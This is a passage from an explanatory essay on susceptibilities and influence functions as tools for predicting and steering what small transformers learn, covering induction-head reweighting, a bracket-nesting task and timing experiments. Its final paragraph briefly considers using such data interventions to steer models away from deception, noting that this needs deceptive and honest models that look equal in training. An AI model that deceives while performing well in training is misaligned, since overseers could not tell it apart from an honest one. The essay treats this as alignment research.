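Baker and colleagues prove that this equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L), where L is the loss on the original data and L′ is the loss on the new source. The covariance is positive if φ and L′ − L tend to rise and fall together across the samples. The formula makes the method practical because researchers can calculate the response from samples around the existing network, without retraining it or sampling again on the changed data.

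If a network has one weight and the loss w²/2, samples drawn at nβ = 100 without a tether have an average loss of 0.005. If we replace 10% of the data with data on which the loss is 3w²/2, the combined loss is steeper, so the samples stay closer to the minimum and their average loss on the original data falls to about 0.0042. The covariance formula, which uses only the first set of samples, predicts 0.0040. If we replaced all the data, the average loss on the original data would be about 0.0017, but the formula would predict −0.005, which is impossible because this loss is never negative. Susceptibilities can therefore be accurate for small changes in the data but useless for large ones, and the change from training to deployment may be large.

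Baker and colleagues' main susceptibility, which they describe as a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC, isn't zero in the example even though the LLC doesn't change. The LLC is 1/2 before and after the data changes because the loss is quadratic in both cases. The susceptibility tracks the loss on the original data, whereas an LLC estimate on the new data would use the new loss.

Researchers can also calculate a susceptibility for one attention head and one token by letting only that head's weights vary. After they subtract the head's average across tokens, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

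Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 heads of the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and reflected where words begin and end. The second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four independently trained models, though it explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Earlier work had identified the circuit, so this result confirms that the method can recover a known structure but doesn't yet test a prediction about training.

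### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

*Patterning* reverses the calculation. If susceptibilities predict how a network's structure responds to each change in the data, one can choose a desired response and solve for the smallest change that should produce it. For the induction circuit, the solution is to reweight tokens by how strongly they show the pattern Baker and colleagues found. Giving more weight to the tokens most associated with the circuit should make it form sooner, and giving them less should delay or prevent it.

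The experimenters trained 16 new models, four each with the loss on the most strongly associated tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and continued repeated patterns more strongly. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. All the changes were in the predicted direction.

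The intervention also had side effects. All three altered weightings gave a higher loss on the original data than normal training did, and suppressing the circuit changed how heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

A network would be expected to learn a pattern less well when its training ignores the clearest examples. To show that susceptibilities add something, researchers would need to compare them with a simpler way of choosing tokens, such as searching the text for repeated pairs. Calculating the weights also took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as many as training the model. The favourable scaling of checkpoint measurements doesn't help much here, because larger models also train on more tokens and this experiment needed a susceptibility for each token. *Patterning* suggests training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

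### Choosing between two rules

The other main experiment in *Patterning* is closer to the alignment problem, because two solutions fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. A small transformer is trained to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't correctly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because it will accept them only if it learned to count.

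Both solutions have essentially zero training loss, so the Bayesian theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower λ. The experimenters looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings, compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted, and looked at the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups.

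Two types of incorrect string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and for most of their length they have more brackets closed than opened, as in "))(())". The experimenters wrote rules to generate more strings of each type, used these to replace other incorrect strings in the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

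| Training set | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | raise it for networks that check nesting | rose for those networks and barely changed for those that count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | raise it for networks that count | fell for all networks, most for those that check nesting | 0.497 |

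The "almost nested" strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved the networks towards checking nesting, as intended, but the LLC of the counting solution fell instead of rising. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The difference between a susceptibility and a change in the LLC could also have contributed.

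Both results have a simpler explanation. The example strings "(())))" and "))(())" contain the same brackets in a different order, so the task is the same for a network that counts brackets. A network that checks nesting can detect the error at the first bracket of "))(())", but not until the fifth bracket of "(())))". Adding strings like "))(())" therefore makes the nesting rule easier to learn, and adding strings like "(())))" makes it harder. This would also explain why, in both cases, the LLC changed most for the networks that check nesting.

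The explanation doesn't require a posterior or a learning coefficient. But it is easy to give after seeing the strings, which the susceptibilities picked out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can find influential examples, and weaker evidence that it works by changing λ.

### When to change the data

Susceptibilities can also vary during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how the effect of one training example on another changes between stages of training. Its measure, the Bayesian influence function, is minus the covariance between the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that giving the first example more weight should lower the loss on the second.

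Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak or change sign at a phase transition. Suppose the posterior is divided between two regions, with a share p in one and 1 − p in the other. For each example, the average loss may differ between the regions. The covariance between the losses on two examples then includes an extra term, which is p(1 − p) times the product of their differences. If those differences are 0.4 and 0.5, the extra term is 0.05 when the regions have equal shares and about 0.01 when one has 95%.

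Lee and colleagues tested this in a linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" at first helps the network with "sparrow", because both are animals, but later interferes when the network has to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the "dog" example produced a similar pattern. However, they also derived the pattern from the equations of gradient descent for this network, without using a posterior. The peaks therefore don't show that anything like a Bayesian phase transition took place.

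A test on a language model with 3 million parameters was more demanding because it checked a prediction about timing. Lee and colleagues used a simple rule to find tokens that repeated an earlier pattern, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 4 during one window of 500 training steps. They expected the extra weight to help most when the measured influence between such tokens was most strongly negative. In the unmodified model, this influence declined slowly for the first 2,000 steps and quickly after that, and induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

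Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. From step 2,000 to 2,500 it barely changed when they formed, and in the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. This is the best evidence that these measures can predict something a researcher wouldn't have guessed, since one might expect extra weight to help at any time. But all the runs started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order, so the experiment needs to be repeated with other seeds.

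In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and saved it every 100 steps. The score on a standard test for induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did, so the influence measure gave no early warning. Researchers who already know what they are looking for may do better with a test designed for it.

### Prediction without a Bayesian learner

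Most of this success came from quantities other than the LLC. The induction experiment in *Patterning* used susceptibilities of individual heads, and the timing experiment used influence functions. Only the bracket experiment was designed to change the LLC, which moved as intended for one of the two modified datasets. These measures are related because they all come from sampling around a trained network, but a good result for one doesn't validate the others.

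The covariance formula is exact for the local posterior, whatever produced the network at its centre. It predicts the effect of training on changed data only if networks trained by SGD respond to the change as the posterior does. *Patterning* assumes that SGD finds the solutions a posterior favours and counts its results as further evidence for this. The results are compatible with that assumption but could also occur without it.

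Influence functions are connected to SGD more directly, through its gradients. If the tether is the main constraint on the samples, the covariance between two examples' losses is approximately the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. The same dot product determines how much one small SGD step on the first example reduces the loss on the second. If the dot product is 3 and γ is 300, the covariance is 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step reduces the second loss by about 0.03. Influence functions could therefore predict the effects of SGD even if SGD never approximates a posterior. This argument covers only short stretches of training, so it doesn't explain why a change in the data would lead training to a different final solution, as in the bracket experiment.

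So under the geometric reading, these measures can do more than describe a network. But the intervention tests described here all come from Timaeus or projects with Timaeus researchers, and all used small models.

Using the bracket method to steer a model away from deception would also require examples of deceptive and honest models that perform equally well in training, and a reliable way to tell them apart. Developers may not have these. The experimenters could compare networks that counted with networks that checked nesting because they had trained both kinds and could distinguish them using the omitted strings. *Patterning* describes its alignment applications as prospective and acknowledges that the connection between its measurements and safety still needs study.
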